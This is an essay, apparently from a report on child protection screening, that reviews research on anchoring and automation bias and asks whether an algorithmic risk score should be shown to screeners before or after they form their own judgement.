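In the best-known experiment on anchoring, Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, asked people what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. They first spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant for a number between 0 and 100. The participant said whether the true percentage was higher or lower than that number, then gave an estimate. The median estimate was 25 in the group that got a 10 and 45 in the group that got a 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

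The anchors were 55 points apart and the median estimates 20 points apart, so the wheel moved people by about 36% of the difference. People gave this obviously random number roughly as much weight as they give a real opinion from someone of unknown quality, which moved them by 37% on average. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because the first compares groups and the second compares a person's first and final answers.

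Professional experience does not remove anchoring. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006), in *Playing Dice with Criminal Sentences*, had legal professionals determine a prosecutor's sentencing demand by rolling dice, which the researchers had loaded. Those who rolled a high number gave a shoplifter about eight months on average, compared with about five for those who rolled a low number. Anchoring has also replicated more reliably than many findings in psychology. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, put four anchoring questions to more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found large effects on all four.

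Psychologists have two main explanations for anchoring, and they suggest different remedies.

According to the first explanation, people start from the anchor and adjust until they reach an answer that seems plausible. Adjusting takes effort, so they tend to stop too soon. A screener who starts from a score of 40% might stop at 30%, though she would have settled on 15% if she had kept going. If this is right, she needs more time and fewer distractions.

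The second explanation is selective recall. To judge whether the anchor could be right, a person thinks of facts that would make it right, and those facts are the easiest to remember when she makes her estimate. A screener who sees a score of 17 may think of the missed dental appointment but not of the grandmother's suppers. Extra time might not help her, because she could spend it finding more facts that fit the score. She would do better to consider the case before she sees the score, or to look deliberately for reasons it might be wrong.

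The second explanation fits the failure of payments in the wheel experiment somewhat better, since a reward should encourage people to keep adjusting. But evidence from a task with AI advice supports the first. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained 47 online workers to predict whether students would pass a course from facts such as their absences and past failures. The workers then judged 36 students with an AI prediction on the screen. For eight of these students, the researchers had reversed a correct prediction, so the AI was wrong about a case the workers had a fair chance of getting right.

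Each worker had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student, depending on the block, and the researchers randomised the order of the blocks. Workers disagreed with the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. Their disagreement with the other predictions stayed near 10%, so the extra time did not make them more likely to disagree with predictions in general.

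The trend was only just statistically significant. No group worked without the AI, so some of the workers who agreed with a wrong prediction might have made the same mistake alone. Extra time could also have improved their reasoning generally, without reducing anchoring specifically. Workers with 25 seconds still accepted a third of the wrong predictions, so an agency that shows the score early shouldn't expect a longer meeting to cancel the score's influence.

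### From a wheel of fortune to a risk score

Anchoring experiments with random numbers show that a number can influence people for bad reasons, but not that people who move towards a useful number move too far. Any movement towards the number on a wheel of fortune is an error, because the wheel contains no information about the United Nations. A risk score does contain information about the family, and a screener who ignored it would often do worse.

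Rastogi and colleagues express the difference in a formula. They start from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior odds of an outcome by the strength of each piece of evidence, and add exponents to represent bias. In terms of screening, it becomes:

final odds = (evidence from the file)^α × (evidence from the score)^β × (prior odds)^γ

If all three exponents equal 1, the screener weighs everything correctly. Anchoring on the score means β is greater than 1, and confirmation bias means γ is greater than 1.

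Suppose a family's prior odds of a removal are 1 to 9, a chance of 10%. The facts in the file are twice as common among families where a court later removes a child as among other families, and the family's score is three times as common. The correct final odds are 2 × 3 × 1/9, or 6 to 9, which is a chance of 40%. If the screener is anchored and β is 2, the score counts as 3², or 9, instead of 3. With the same evidence, the final odds become 2 to 1, a chance of 67%.

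The formula treats the file and the score as separate evidence, but in child protection they overlap, because the score largely summarises records that the screener also reads. If she raises her estimate because of three earlier investigations, then raises it again because the score is high, she may count those investigations twice. The right value of β would then be below 1, and a screener could give the score a normal amount of weight and still give it too much.

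Showing the score last does not prevent this double counting, because a screener can still add the score to a judgement she has already made. But her first estimate would help the agency find out whether this happens.

The wheel experiment may also overstate the effect of a number that merely appears on a screen, because Tversky and Kahneman made participants compare the anchor with the true answer before estimating, which screeners don't have to do. But participants knew the wheel was irrelevant, whereas a screener's agency has told her that the score is worth considering.

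### When an aid takes the place of checking

Supporters of late display also worry about automation bias, in which an early score leads a screener to check less. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, studied this problem among airline pilots and distinguished two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automated aid does not report it. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's wrong instruction without checking it or despite evidence against it.

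A screener would make an omission error if they passed over a new injury because the score was low, and a commission error if they investigated the nine-year-old's family because of a stranger's jail record.

The psychologist Linda Skitka measured how often people make each error in a laboratory task. In the first study of *Automation*, her report for NASA, 80 students operated a simple flight simulator. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, watched four gauges and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and the map were always right.

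The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although the correct information was on the same screen. Only one student followed none, and almost a quarter followed all six.

Distrusting the aid did not prevent the students' errors. On average, they thought it detected about 81% of events, when it detected 94%. Those who felt that it let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds. Telling screeners that the score is imperfect may therefore not change what they do.

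Yet the students with the aid did better overall, with about 89 correct responses against 84 for those without it. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events where the aid was right, and lost about 6 on the 12 where it was wrong or silent. At those rates, the aid would have stopped being useful if it had failed on about one event in five, assuming that people relied on it just as much. Showing the score late may therefore protect cases where the score is wrong but harm cases where an early score would have helped.

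Skitka then tested several safeguards with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Adding a second person made no significant difference to either kind of error. Neither did telling students they must verify every instruction, or displaying the word "Verify" beside it. Only training that explained the two kinds of error helped. Students who received it followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after the usual training, but they missed just as many events that the aid failed to announce.

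This is discouraging for an agency that hopes a team discussion or a warning on the screen will limit the influence of an early score. But the second student in each pair also had 75 multiplication problems to do, whereas the members of a RED team all discuss the same referral. With 48 pairs and 48 people working alone, divided among six combinations of training and prompts, the study could also have been too small to detect moderate benefits.

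Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed this research and concluded that attention plays the central role. People monitor an aid poorly when other tasks compete for their attention, and practice alone does not fix this. Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in novices and experts, and in individuals and teams, and concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent it. This is more pessimistic than Skitka's result, but both can be true if training reduces the errors without eliminating them.

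Screening seems likely to create the conditions they describe. A screener may have calls waiting, and a RED team works through a morning's referrals at about 12 minutes each. Showing the score last would help by making staff examine the case before they see a score. It would help less if they notice contrary evidence but discount it because it conflicts with the score. A screener who has discovered the stranger's jail record might still defer to a score of 17, assuming it reflects information she doesn't have.

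More recent work raises these concerns outside aviation. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found that wrong suggestions from an AI system made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms, and that the least experienced were the most likely to follow them. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, published by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes harms ranging from false legal accusations to deaths. Such cases show how serious the errors can be, but not how often a child protection screener would make them or whether showing the score later would have prevented them.

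### Why a fully anchored person makes the algorithm worse

The value of an independent judgement can be stated mathematically. *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias, 2023) models a person and an algorithm working together to pick the best of several items, as when a doctor chooses a diagnostic label. The algorithm ranks all *n* items and shows its top *k* to the person, who picks one.

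In the model, both make mistakes that follow the Mallows distribution, a standard distribution over rankings. The probability of a ranking π is proportional to exp(−φ × d), where d is the number of pairs that π puts in the wrong order. The parameter φ measures accuracy, so a higher φ makes rankings with many mistakes less likely.

Anchoring enters through the definition of a mistake. If the person is independent, her rankings cluster around the true order. If she is anchored, they cluster partly around the algorithm's order:

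d = (1 − w) × (distance from the true order) + w × (distance from the algorithm's order)

The weight w runs from 0 to 1. At 0, the algorithm's ranking has no influence on the screener's. At 1, she treats the algorithm's ranking as the truth and departs from it only by random error.

Donahue and colleagues prove that a person and an algorithm will pick the best item more often together than either would alone if the person's judgement is independent of the algorithm's, the two are equally accurate, and the algorithm shows the person exactly two items. If the person is fully anchored, the pair will pick the best item less often than the algorithm alone. This holds however accurate the person is and however many items she sees, as long as she sees at least two and the algorithm has left out at least one.

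The smallest case shows why. Let there be three items, of which the algorithm shows two, and set φ at 1 for both the person and the algorithm. The model then gives these probabilities:

| Who chooses | Person corrects the algorithm's first choice | Person rejects a correct first choice | Best item chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | – | – | 67% |
| Algorithm with an independent person | 19% | 16% | 69% |
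| Algorithm with a fully anchored person | 7% | 18% | 55% |

The independent person tends to reject the algorithm's first choice when it is wrong, because she has her own information about which item is best. The fully anchored person rejects it 27% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. Because the algorithm's first choice is right more often than its second, rejecting it this way does more harm than good.

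The general proof follows the same logic. It pairs each outcome in which the person corrects the algorithm's mistake with one in which she replaces its correct choice with a wrong one, by swapping the best item and the algorithm's first choice in both rankings. A fully anchored person follows the algorithm's order whatever the items are, so her ranking, given the algorithm's, is equally likely in both outcomes. The algorithm's ranking is more likely in the outcome where it puts the best item first, so overall she is more likely to replace a correct choice than to correct a mistake.

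Full anchoring is an extreme assumption, as Donahue and colleagues acknowledge. The person contributes only noise, and would have matched the algorithm if she had copied it perfectly. In simulations with five items and weaker anchoring, the pair could still beat both the person alone and the algorithm alone when w was fairly small or the algorithm showed only a few items. In experiments on advice, people usually seem to move less than halfway towards it. The weights from those experiments do not translate directly into w, but they are no reason to think that w is close to 1 for screeners.

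Screening also differs from the model because a screener makes a yes-or-no decision about each report, and a risk score doesn't remove either option. We therefore can't use the theorem to predict how many decisions an early score would make worse. But an agency can still learn from it that a screener improves on the tool only to the extent that her disagreements depend on the facts of the case. If two screeners each override the score in a quarter of cases, one can improve the decisions while the other makes them worse.

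Donahue and colleagues also note that a person and an algorithm may make the same errors because they share sources of information. This limits the benefit of showing the score last, since a screener who relies mainly on the family's history will often agree with the score before she sees it.

### Making the screener judge first

Researchers describe recording a provisional judgement before seeing advice as a cognitive forcing measure, because it interrupts the quick response of accepting a suggestion and makes people think about the problem themselves.

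*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of delaying or withholding an AI's suggestion, with 199 participants. Participants chose which ingredient of a meal to replace to reduce its carbohydrates. In one version, they made their own choice before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change it. In another, they had to wait for the suggestion, and in the third they saw it only if they asked. Taken together, the three versions led participants to accept fewer wrong suggestions than when they were simply shown the suggestion with an explanation.

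This supports the idea behind late display, though the pooled result does not isolate the effect of judging first. However, participants gave the worst ratings to the versions that reduced over-reliance the most. People who enjoy demanding thinking also benefited more than others, so an agency might see the most improvement among the screeners who need it least.

In a county office, screeners who dislike having to enter a judgement before seeing the score could easily get round this step by entering anything, then making their real decision once they see the score. The record would suggest that they saw the score only after reaching a judgement, when in fact they saw it before. Asking them to write one or two reasons for the first judgement would make this harder, but every report would take longer.

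An agency could save time by applying the strictest procedure only where it is most useful. Rastogi and colleagues tried something similar in a second experiment, giving people 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high. When participants were also told how confident the AI was, they rejected more of its wrong, low-confidence predictions, but overall accuracy was roughly the same as under the other ways of allocating time.

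If the software required a written judgement only for reports with very high scores, the screener could tell from the requirement that the score was high. An agency that wanted written judgements for only some reports would have to choose those reports by something the screener already knows, such as the type of allegation, or at random.

### When a first judgement becomes an anchor

A screener who records a judgement may feel committed to it, as supporters of early display argue, but she may also anchor on it without wanting to defend it. Tversky and Kahneman showed that people can anchor on their own unfinished reasoning. They gave one group of students five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and gave another group the same time to estimate the product with the numbers in ascending order. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order.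 The correct answer is 40,320, so the students had presumably multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted too little.

A hasty first judgement could have the same effect. If the screener writes "15%" after the call but before searching the records, that figure may lower every later estimate. Asking for her estimate only after she has finished reading would address this. Showing the score late does not protect against a bad first judgement, and an agency that does so is betting that an anchor based on the whole file is better than one based on the score.

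The wording of the first judgement may also affect how easily a screener revises it. A screener who has written "screen out" must reverse herself to change the decision, while one who has written "20%, but I could not confirm who lives in the house" can move to 35% and explain why. Members of a team could write their estimates privately before the discussion, so that nobody has to abandon a position in front of a supervisor. The agency should also not require a written justification only from screeners who change their first decision, because that would discourage them from changing it.

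Another option is for one person to record a judgement without seeing the score and a second person to make the final decision after seeing both. The second person would have no earlier judgement of her own to defend. She might anchor on the score, but she would also see the first person's judgement, which the score had not influenced.

Whichever version an agency chooses, recording the first judgement lets it see whether screeners resist changing their minds. If they hardly ever revise their estimates, or do so only when the score agrees with their first judgement, the agency can compare their first and final estimates with what later happened to the children and find out whether they should have revised them more.

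## Does an early score pull judgement further than a late one?

Both sides of the dispute assume that a score has more influence on people who have not yet committed to a judgement. Joaquin's experiment fits this assumption, but the advice she gave participants was never wrong. Other researchers have compared early and late display with radiologists, physicians and online workers, using aids that made mistakes. Early display slightly increased the radiologists' agreement with the aid. The other experiments found either no clear difference or more accurate decisions when the advice came late.

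A RED team in a county office could see a score before opening the file, but "early" usually meant later than that in these experiments. The radiologists and physicians saw the aid's answer together with the case, and participants in another pair of experiments saw it after reading the case.

### How veterinary radiologists used an AI's findings

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each examined X-rays of 40 dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. An AI tool gave its confidence in each finding as a percentage and flagged those at 60% or above as present. Eleven radiologists saw this output alongside the X-ray. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis, then saw the output and could change their answers.

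Radiologists' final diagnoses matched the AI's on 91% of findings when they saw its output early and 89% when they saw it late. Each figure had a standard error of about 1 percentage point, and the difference was significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.04), which tests only for an effect in the expected direction. The gap is small partly because 93% of the findings were absent, and most of those were easy for the radiologists and the AI to agree on. When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists reported it 71% of the time with early display and 65% with late display (p = 0.07).

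Fogliato and colleagues also compared findings just below and just above the 60% cut-off. The AI's confidence differs little between a finding at 58% and one at 62%, but only the second was flagged. With early display, radiologists reported 20% of the findings just below the cut-off and 48% of those just above it, a rise of 28 points. With late display, the rise was 15 points, from 25% to 40%. The late group made nearly all its diagnoses before seeing any flags, so its rise probably reflects real differences between the two sets of findings, or chance. The 13-point difference between the groups is therefore a better estimate of the flag's influence than the full 28 points. A statistical model covering the full range of confidence gave a similar difference (24 points against 11, p < 0.01).

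Showing the AI's output late had almost no effect. The eight radiologists changed only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses, and when their diagnosis differed from the AI's, they kept their own about 95% of the time. Their agreement with the AI rose by about half a percentage point after they saw its output. Douglas County's teams were similarly reluctant to change a decision when a late score conflicted with it. If an agency shows the score last, staff could look at it but rarely use it.

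The extra agreement in the early group came mostly from findings that did not need urgent care. When the AI flagged one of these, the early group reported it 76% of the time and the late group 65%. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues made this comparison only after seeing the main results. They suggest that radiologists may have put more effort into the critical findings. If screeners behave the same way, an early score would influence routine reports more than alarming ones.

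Accuracy was 91% with early display and 90% with late display, against 94% for the AI alone. These figures are a poor measure of skill, because marking every finding absent would have scored 93%. The results are more informative for findings on which radiologists seldom disagree. When the AI was right about one of these, the early group was right 96% of the time and the late group 94%. When the AI was wrong, the early group was right 62% of the time and the late group 66%. One would expect this pattern if early display simply made people follow the AI more. But the gap when the AI was wrong could easily be due to chance, since the standard errors were 2 and 4 points.

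Showing the score early also made the radiologists agree more with one another. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the early group scored 0.55 and the late group 0.49. Two RED teams can reach different decisions on the same referral, so a county might welcome more agreement, provided that the score's extra influence was justified.

Fogliato and colleagues balanced the two groups for experience and for previous work labelling images for AI, but they do not say that they assigned people at random. Only 19 of the 24 radiologists they selected completed the task. With so few people in each group, one or two who were unusually trusting or sceptical could account for much of the difference.

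### Time, confidence and second opinions

Recording a provisional diagnosis did not noticeably slow the radiologists down. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray, but individuals' speeds varied so much that the experiment could have missed a difference of more than a minute.

The late group nevertheless thought less of the AI. When asked whether it had made them faster, they rated it 2.5 out of 7 on average, against 4.2 in the early group (p = 0.05). They found it useful for 17% of the images, compared with 36% in the early group, though the difference was not statistically significant. Some radiologists complained that the tool did not fit smoothly into their work. Screeners might resist late display for the same reason, even if it took no extra time.

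The two groups gave similar probabilities for the findings they reported, so timing had no visible effect on that measure of confidence, but it may have affected whether they wanted a colleague's opinion. When a radiologist reported a finding that the AI had not flagged, the early group asked for a second opinion 11% of the time and the late group 6%. For critical findings, the rates were 22% and 9%.

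Fogliato and colleagues think the early group may have considered the AI's output more carefully. Alternatively, seeing the AI's answer first may have made these radiologists less sure of their own. The difference could also be due to chance, since the standard errors for critical findings were 7 and 6 points. Asking a colleague is a useful response to disagreement, and an agency using late display could require it whenever the score and the provisional judgement are far apart.

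### Wrong advice before and after a judgement

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments that used deliberate AI errors. In the first, 150 people from Spain read three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements, and judged whether the defendant's probability of guilt was high, medium or low. A fictitious AI system agreed with the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

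The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two orders. One group first confirmed or changed the AI's assessment, then gave its own judgement with that assessment no longer on the screen. The other group judged first, then confirmed or changed the AI's assessment. Both groups had already read the statements, so the study compared showing the assessment midway through the process with showing it at the end.

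The table gives the share of each group whose answer fitted the statements in the third case, where the AI was wrong.

| Answer | AI shown first | Judgement first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement, with the AI's assessment off the screen | 37% | 66% |
| Confirming or changing the AI's assessment | 34% | 43% |

The gap in the first row is large and statistically significant, but the 66% comes from people who had not yet seen the AI's answer. Once this second group saw the advice, its accuracy fell to 43%. The gap shows that wrong advice misleads people, but it does not establish Agudo and colleagues' conclusion that wrong support is particularly harmful when it comes before a person's own judgement.

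For an agency choosing between the two orders, the relevant comparison is the accuracy of each group's final answers, which was 37% when the AI came first and 43% when people judged first. With about 75 people in each group, the true difference could be from about 9 points in favour of showing the AI first to 22 points in favour of judging first.

Few people adopted the wrong assessment outright (15 in the group that saw it first and 10 in the other group). Most of those who answered incorrectly when they confirmed or changed the assessment chose "medium" instead. This is consistent with anchoring, but it could also mean that people knew the AI's assessment conflicted with the statements and chose a compromise.

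The second experiment had 260 participants, all native Spanish speakers, and nine cases. The AI was wrong about three of them. Participants now rated the probability of guilt from 0 to 100. When the statements pointed to innocence but the AI suggested guilt, people who had seen its assessment gave an average rating of 28, compared with 18 among those who had not seen it yet. When the statements pointed to guilt and the AI suggested innocence, the averages were 71 and 80. Wrong advice moved judgements by about 9 or 10 points. When the AI was right, seeing its assessment made no significant difference.

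The order again made no clear difference when people confirmed or changed the AI's assessment. About 30% of the group that saw the AI's assessment first and 31% of the group that judged first were accurate in all three misleading cases. The margin of error on the difference was about 11 points.

*Designing AI-Based Work Processes* (Yin, Ngiam and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which physicians who saw an AI's advice after making an initial diagnosis performed better than those who saw it together with the clinical information. A third group, which had no AI, performed worst. The physicians thought aloud as they worked so that the researchers could study their reasoning.

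The late group was better than the early group at telling correct advice from incorrect advice, and it gained more from good advice that contradicted its first diagnosis. This is evidence against a central argument for early display, which is that people who have committed to a judgement will dismiss a score that contradicts it. Yin and colleagues' explanation is that the late group used the clinical information more thoroughly and engaged more actively with the AI's reasoning.

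Thinking aloud may also have contributed, since someone who has to talk through a disagreement cannot dismiss it without comment. RED teams also talk through their decisions, but Douglas County's teams often used that discussion to find fault with the tool. The abstract of the physicians' study ranks the three groups but gives no effect sizes, so it supports late display without showing how much an agency might gain.

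### Predicting what defendants will do

Two studies of criminal justice used a task closer to risk scoring. In the first, *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, 2021), online workers predicted whether people sentenced in Pennsylvania would be rearrested. According to *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reused the data, each participant judged 40 offenders and learned the true outcome for the first 14. For the rest, some participants saw an algorithm's prediction upfront, while others made their own prediction first, then saw the algorithm's and could revise.

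Fogliato and colleagues later wrote that this experiment did not detect anchoring or a difference in performance between the two timings. The practice cases may help explain this, because they let participants learn how hard re-arrest is to predict before seeing any advice. The algorithm was right in 67% of the cases that *Beyond AI advice* selected. But failing to detect a difference does not show that the timings had the same effect, especially since the overall gap in agreement among the radiologists was only two points.

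In the second study, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen found that showing the score after a first judgement worked best. In the pretrial task, 1,156 participants estimated the chance that a defendant released before trial would fail to appear in court or be arrested again. In the loan task, a separate group of 732 estimated the chance that a borrower would default. The researchers divided the participants at random among six conditions.

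In the condition closest to early display, participants saw the algorithm's prediction next to a description of the person. In the "Update" condition, they first predicted from the description alone, then saw the algorithm's prediction and predicted again. A control group never saw the algorithm's prediction. In the remaining conditions, participants saw the algorithm's prediction prefilled as their answer, received an explanation of it, or learned the outcome after each case.

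Green and Chen scored each prediction with this formula:

score = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the defendant violates the terms of release and 0 if not, so a prediction of 30% scores 0.91 for a defendant who complies and 0.51 for one who does not. The Update condition had the highest average score in both tasks, but Fogliato and colleagues describe the gain from predicting first as marginal. Even with the algorithm's help, participants did worse on average than the algorithm alone.

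Participants in the Update condition may also have benefited from considering each case twice, rather than from seeing the algorithm's figure later. Some participants who could see the figure from the start chose not to use it at first, and one reported trying not to look at it until reaching a conclusion. These participants were in effect seeing the figure late, which would shrink the measured difference between the conditions. Screeners could also put off looking at a score that was on the screen when they opened a file.

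Green and Chen also found a way to estimate the influence of an early score. They adapted the weight of advice, replacing the missing first estimate with the average prediction that the control group made about the same case:

influence = (prediction − control group's average) ÷ (algorithm's figure − control group's average)

Suppose the control group gives a defendant a 20% chance of a violation, the algorithm gives 40%, and a participant who saw the algorithm's figure from the start says 30%. The influence is 0.5, because 30% is halfway between 20% and 40%. This influence figure means little for one person, who might have said 30% anyway, but such differences should largely cancel out over many people if the researchers assign participants to groups at random. A county could compare early and late display in the same way if a third group of screeners judged the same reports without a score.

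### How good the first predictions already were

*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) reanalysed the pretrial data from the Update condition. The participant's first answer was more accurate than the algorithm's in 36% of predictions and equally accurate in another 30%, so it was at least as accurate in 66%. Where the two were equally accurate, the participant had chosen the same figure as the algorithm before seeing it.

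This makes the algorithm seem much less useful than it was, because the comparison counts how often each side came closer to the outcome, not by how much. Suppose an algorithm gives every defendant a 30% chance of a violation, and 30 out of 100 commit one. A participant who always says 10% will be closer than the algorithm for the 70 who comply. But she will be so far off for the other 30 that her average score will be 0.75, against 0.79 for the algorithm.

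The reanalysis shows that late advice can do harm. When a participant's first prediction was strictly better than the algorithm's, seeing the algorithm's figure made the final prediction worse 32% of the time. That amounts to about 12% of all predictions. The Update condition still produced the best average score, so gains on other predictions must have outweighed these losses.

Noti and Chen then reran the Update condition with 220 new participants, who each judged 50 defendants. Their average score was 0.770, compared with 0.719 for participants who received no advice and about 0.80 for the algorithm. The margins of error were less than 0.01, so late advice clearly helped. This experiment had no early condition, so it does not show whether earlier advice would have helped more.

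The new data also suggest that first judgements soon stop being independent of the algorithm. The first predictions in the Update condition were at least as accurate as the algorithm's 58% of the time, against 52% among people who never saw the algorithm. Their overall spread was also much closer to that of the algorithm's predictions. Participants had apparently learned from earlier cases what sort of number to expect, much as some caseworkers in Douglas County guessed the score before looking. Showing the score late keeps it out of a screener's first judgement of that case, but hundreds of earlier scores can still influence that judgement.

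Participants who saw advice in every case gave it a weight of 0.32, while those who saw it in a little over a third of cases, chosen at random, gave it a weight of 0.77. Both groups saw the advice after making a first prediction, so showing advice late does not always make it easy to dismiss. Noti and Chen had suspected that people discount advice when it appears every time. Another explanation is that participants who saw it in every case had already learned much of what they could from the algorithm, and so had less reason to change their predictions.

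An agency could not easily use this effect by showing scores at random, because it would withhold useful information about some children. But in an experiment on timing, researchers who show late advice only a few times may overestimate how much attention screeners will give it when every report has a score.

### Anchoring under time pressure

Screeners often have to work quickly, and a recent study of pathology staff suggests that haste increases the influence of an early score. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 people, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Participants first did this alone, then repeated it at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, they had a 10-second countdown for half of the images.

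The study compared work with and without the AI, and with and without time pressure. It did not vary when the AI's estimate appeared, so it shows how much people rely on an aid that is visible while they make their own estimate, but not whether they would rely on it less if they saw it later.

Rosbach and colleagues modelled each final estimate as a weighted combination of the participant's earlier estimate and the AI's. Without time pressure, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.41 and the participant's own had 0.57. With the countdown, the AI's weight rose to 0.48 and the participant's fell to 0.50. A separate measure of reliance on the AI also rose under time pressure, from 0.48 to 0.54 (p = 0.017). In Rastogi and colleagues' study, workers also accepted more wrong predictions when they had less time.

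These weights probably overstate the AI's influence. If an expert makes two rough estimates of the same image, the second will not exactly match the first, and a reasonably accurate AI's estimate will help predict the second even if the expert ignores it. The AI would therefore receive some weight even without anchoring. Time pressure could increase that weight just by making the first estimates less precise.

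The AI improved the estimates on average, but it did not always help participants get on the right side of a cut-off. Molecular tests can require a minimum share of tumour cells, and Rosbach and colleagues used a cut-off of 25% to classify the estimates as right or wrong. Participants changed from a wrong classification to the AI's right one 29 times, and from a right classification to the AI's wrong one 38 times. The second kind of change made up 7% of all AI-assisted estimates, with or without the countdown, but in those cases the final estimates were off by an average of 28 points under time pressure and 19 points without it.

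More experienced staff relied on the AI less, so showing the score early might have the largest effect on new screeners on busy days. This is a guess based on evidence from a different profession, but a county could test it by recording each screener's experience and the number of reports waiting.

### Why the results conflict

The experiments that compared early and late display differ in so many ways that no single feature can explain their results.

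| Experiment | Participants | What the aid showed | How often it was wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fogliato and colleagues (2022) | 19 veterinary radiologists | A probability and a verdict | 6% of findings, but 48% of flags | Slightly more agreement with early display; similar accuracy |
| Agudo and colleagues, two experiments | 150 and 260 laypeople | High or low probability of guilt | One case in three | No clear difference once both groups had seen the advice |
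| Yin and colleagues | Physicians | Diagnostic advice with reasons | Sometimes; no rate in the abstract | Better diagnoses with late display |
| Fogliato and colleagues (2021) | Online workers | A prediction of re-arrest | About a third of a selected set of cases | No difference detected |
| Green and Chen | 1,156 and 732 online workers, across six conditions | A probability | No single error rate | Best predictions with late display |

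Some of the conflict comes from comparing results on influence with results on accuracy. If early advice always has more influence, it will improve decisions when the aid is more accurate than the person, as Joaquin's perfect adviser was, and worsen them when the person is more accurate. Testing whether timing changes influence requires measuring agreement with the aid or using a measure like Green and Chen's.

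A verdict may also influence people more than a number because it indicates what to do. The radiologists saw a percentage for every finding, but their behaviour changed sharply at the point where the AI added a flag. In child protection, a screener who sees only a score of 17 has to decide what it means, while Allegheny's high-risk label comes with a preselected decision. Showing the label early could therefore have a larger effect than showing the number early.

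Professional experience alone does not explain the pattern. The radiologists almost never revised their first answers, while the physicians made good use of late advice that contradicted their first judgements. The physicians could examine the AI's reasoning, but the radiologists saw only a percentage and a flag, which fits Yaniv's explanation that people discount advice because they cannot see the reasons for it. The radiologists also had 33 answers to reconsider for each image. A screener has only one decision to reconsider, like a physician making a diagnosis, but usually sees a score without reasons, as the radiologists did.

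Feedback could also have weakened the effect of timing in some experiments. The participants who predicted re-arrest learned the true outcome of 14 cases before they saw any advice. Screeners may wait months to find out whether a child whose report they closed came to harm, and may never find out. They have fewer chances to learn how far to trust the score, so it could influence them more than it influenced participants who received immediate feedback.

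Chance could also explain why the results appear to conflict. The radiology experiment had only 19 participants, and neither experiment on judging guilt could rule out a difference of about 10 points in final accuracy. Timing could therefore have had the same modest effect in every experiment.

*Anchor-In-The-Loop* (Suffel, 2026) describes a laboratory experiment that should help separate two of these influences. Participants will make a series of forecasts with a fallible AI, either seeing its advice first or making their own forecast first. Within each order, some will receive a warning about the AI's accuracy. Suffel has published the design but no results. If a warning greatly reduces the influence of early advice, an agency could show the score early with less risk. But Skitka's students followed wrong instructions even though they knew the aid could fail, so a warning may not help much.

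## Is moving towards the score a mistake?

A good score should change a reasonable person's estimate, so greater agreement with an early score is not in itself evidence of bias. In *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback*, people predicting whether game-show contestants would cooperate relied more on an algorithm's flags when they saw the flags before the video than after it, but algorithms were much better at the task than people were. Calling the extra agreement a mistake requires a standard for how much the score should have influenced people.

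### Collins's objection to the word "bias"

Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, criticises Rastogi and colleagues for labelling their workers' behaviour without such a standard. The researchers told the workers that the AI was 85% accurate and chose practice cases that matched that figure. The AI was only 58% accurate on the test cases, partly because the researchers had reversed some of its predictions. Workers who trusted the AI were acting on the best evidence they had. Collins therefore suggests treating the AI's prediction as a prior, a starting belief that a person updates as they learn more.

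In the second experiment, the AI was about as accurate as people working alone. People who saw its predictions did better than unaided people when it was right and worse when it was wrong. Collins points out that they could have avoided all of these losses, which look like harm from anchoring, only by ignoring the AI and giving up the gains too.

He thinks the more common problem is that anchors are too weak. Statistical models usually predict better than people, and people who use a model usually do worse than the model alone. He reanalysed data from an earlier experiment and found that people's changes to a model's forecasts made no overall difference in one group and increased the errors in another.

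This argument favours early display where the score predicts better than the screener. But Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025) note in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* that an algorithm can predict better on average while a person sometimes has private information that would improve the prediction.

A screener whose reliance on scores is reasonable on average can therefore still be making a mistake, if she gives accurate and inaccurate scores the same weight. If she discovers that a stranger's jail record raised a score, she should give that score less weight than usual, however accurate the tool is in general.

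Collins's own reading of the second experiment supports this reply. The conditions that made people less likely to follow wrong predictions also made them less likely to follow right ones, so overall accuracy barely changed. The conditions affected how much people relied on the AI, but did not make them much better at choosing when to rely on it.

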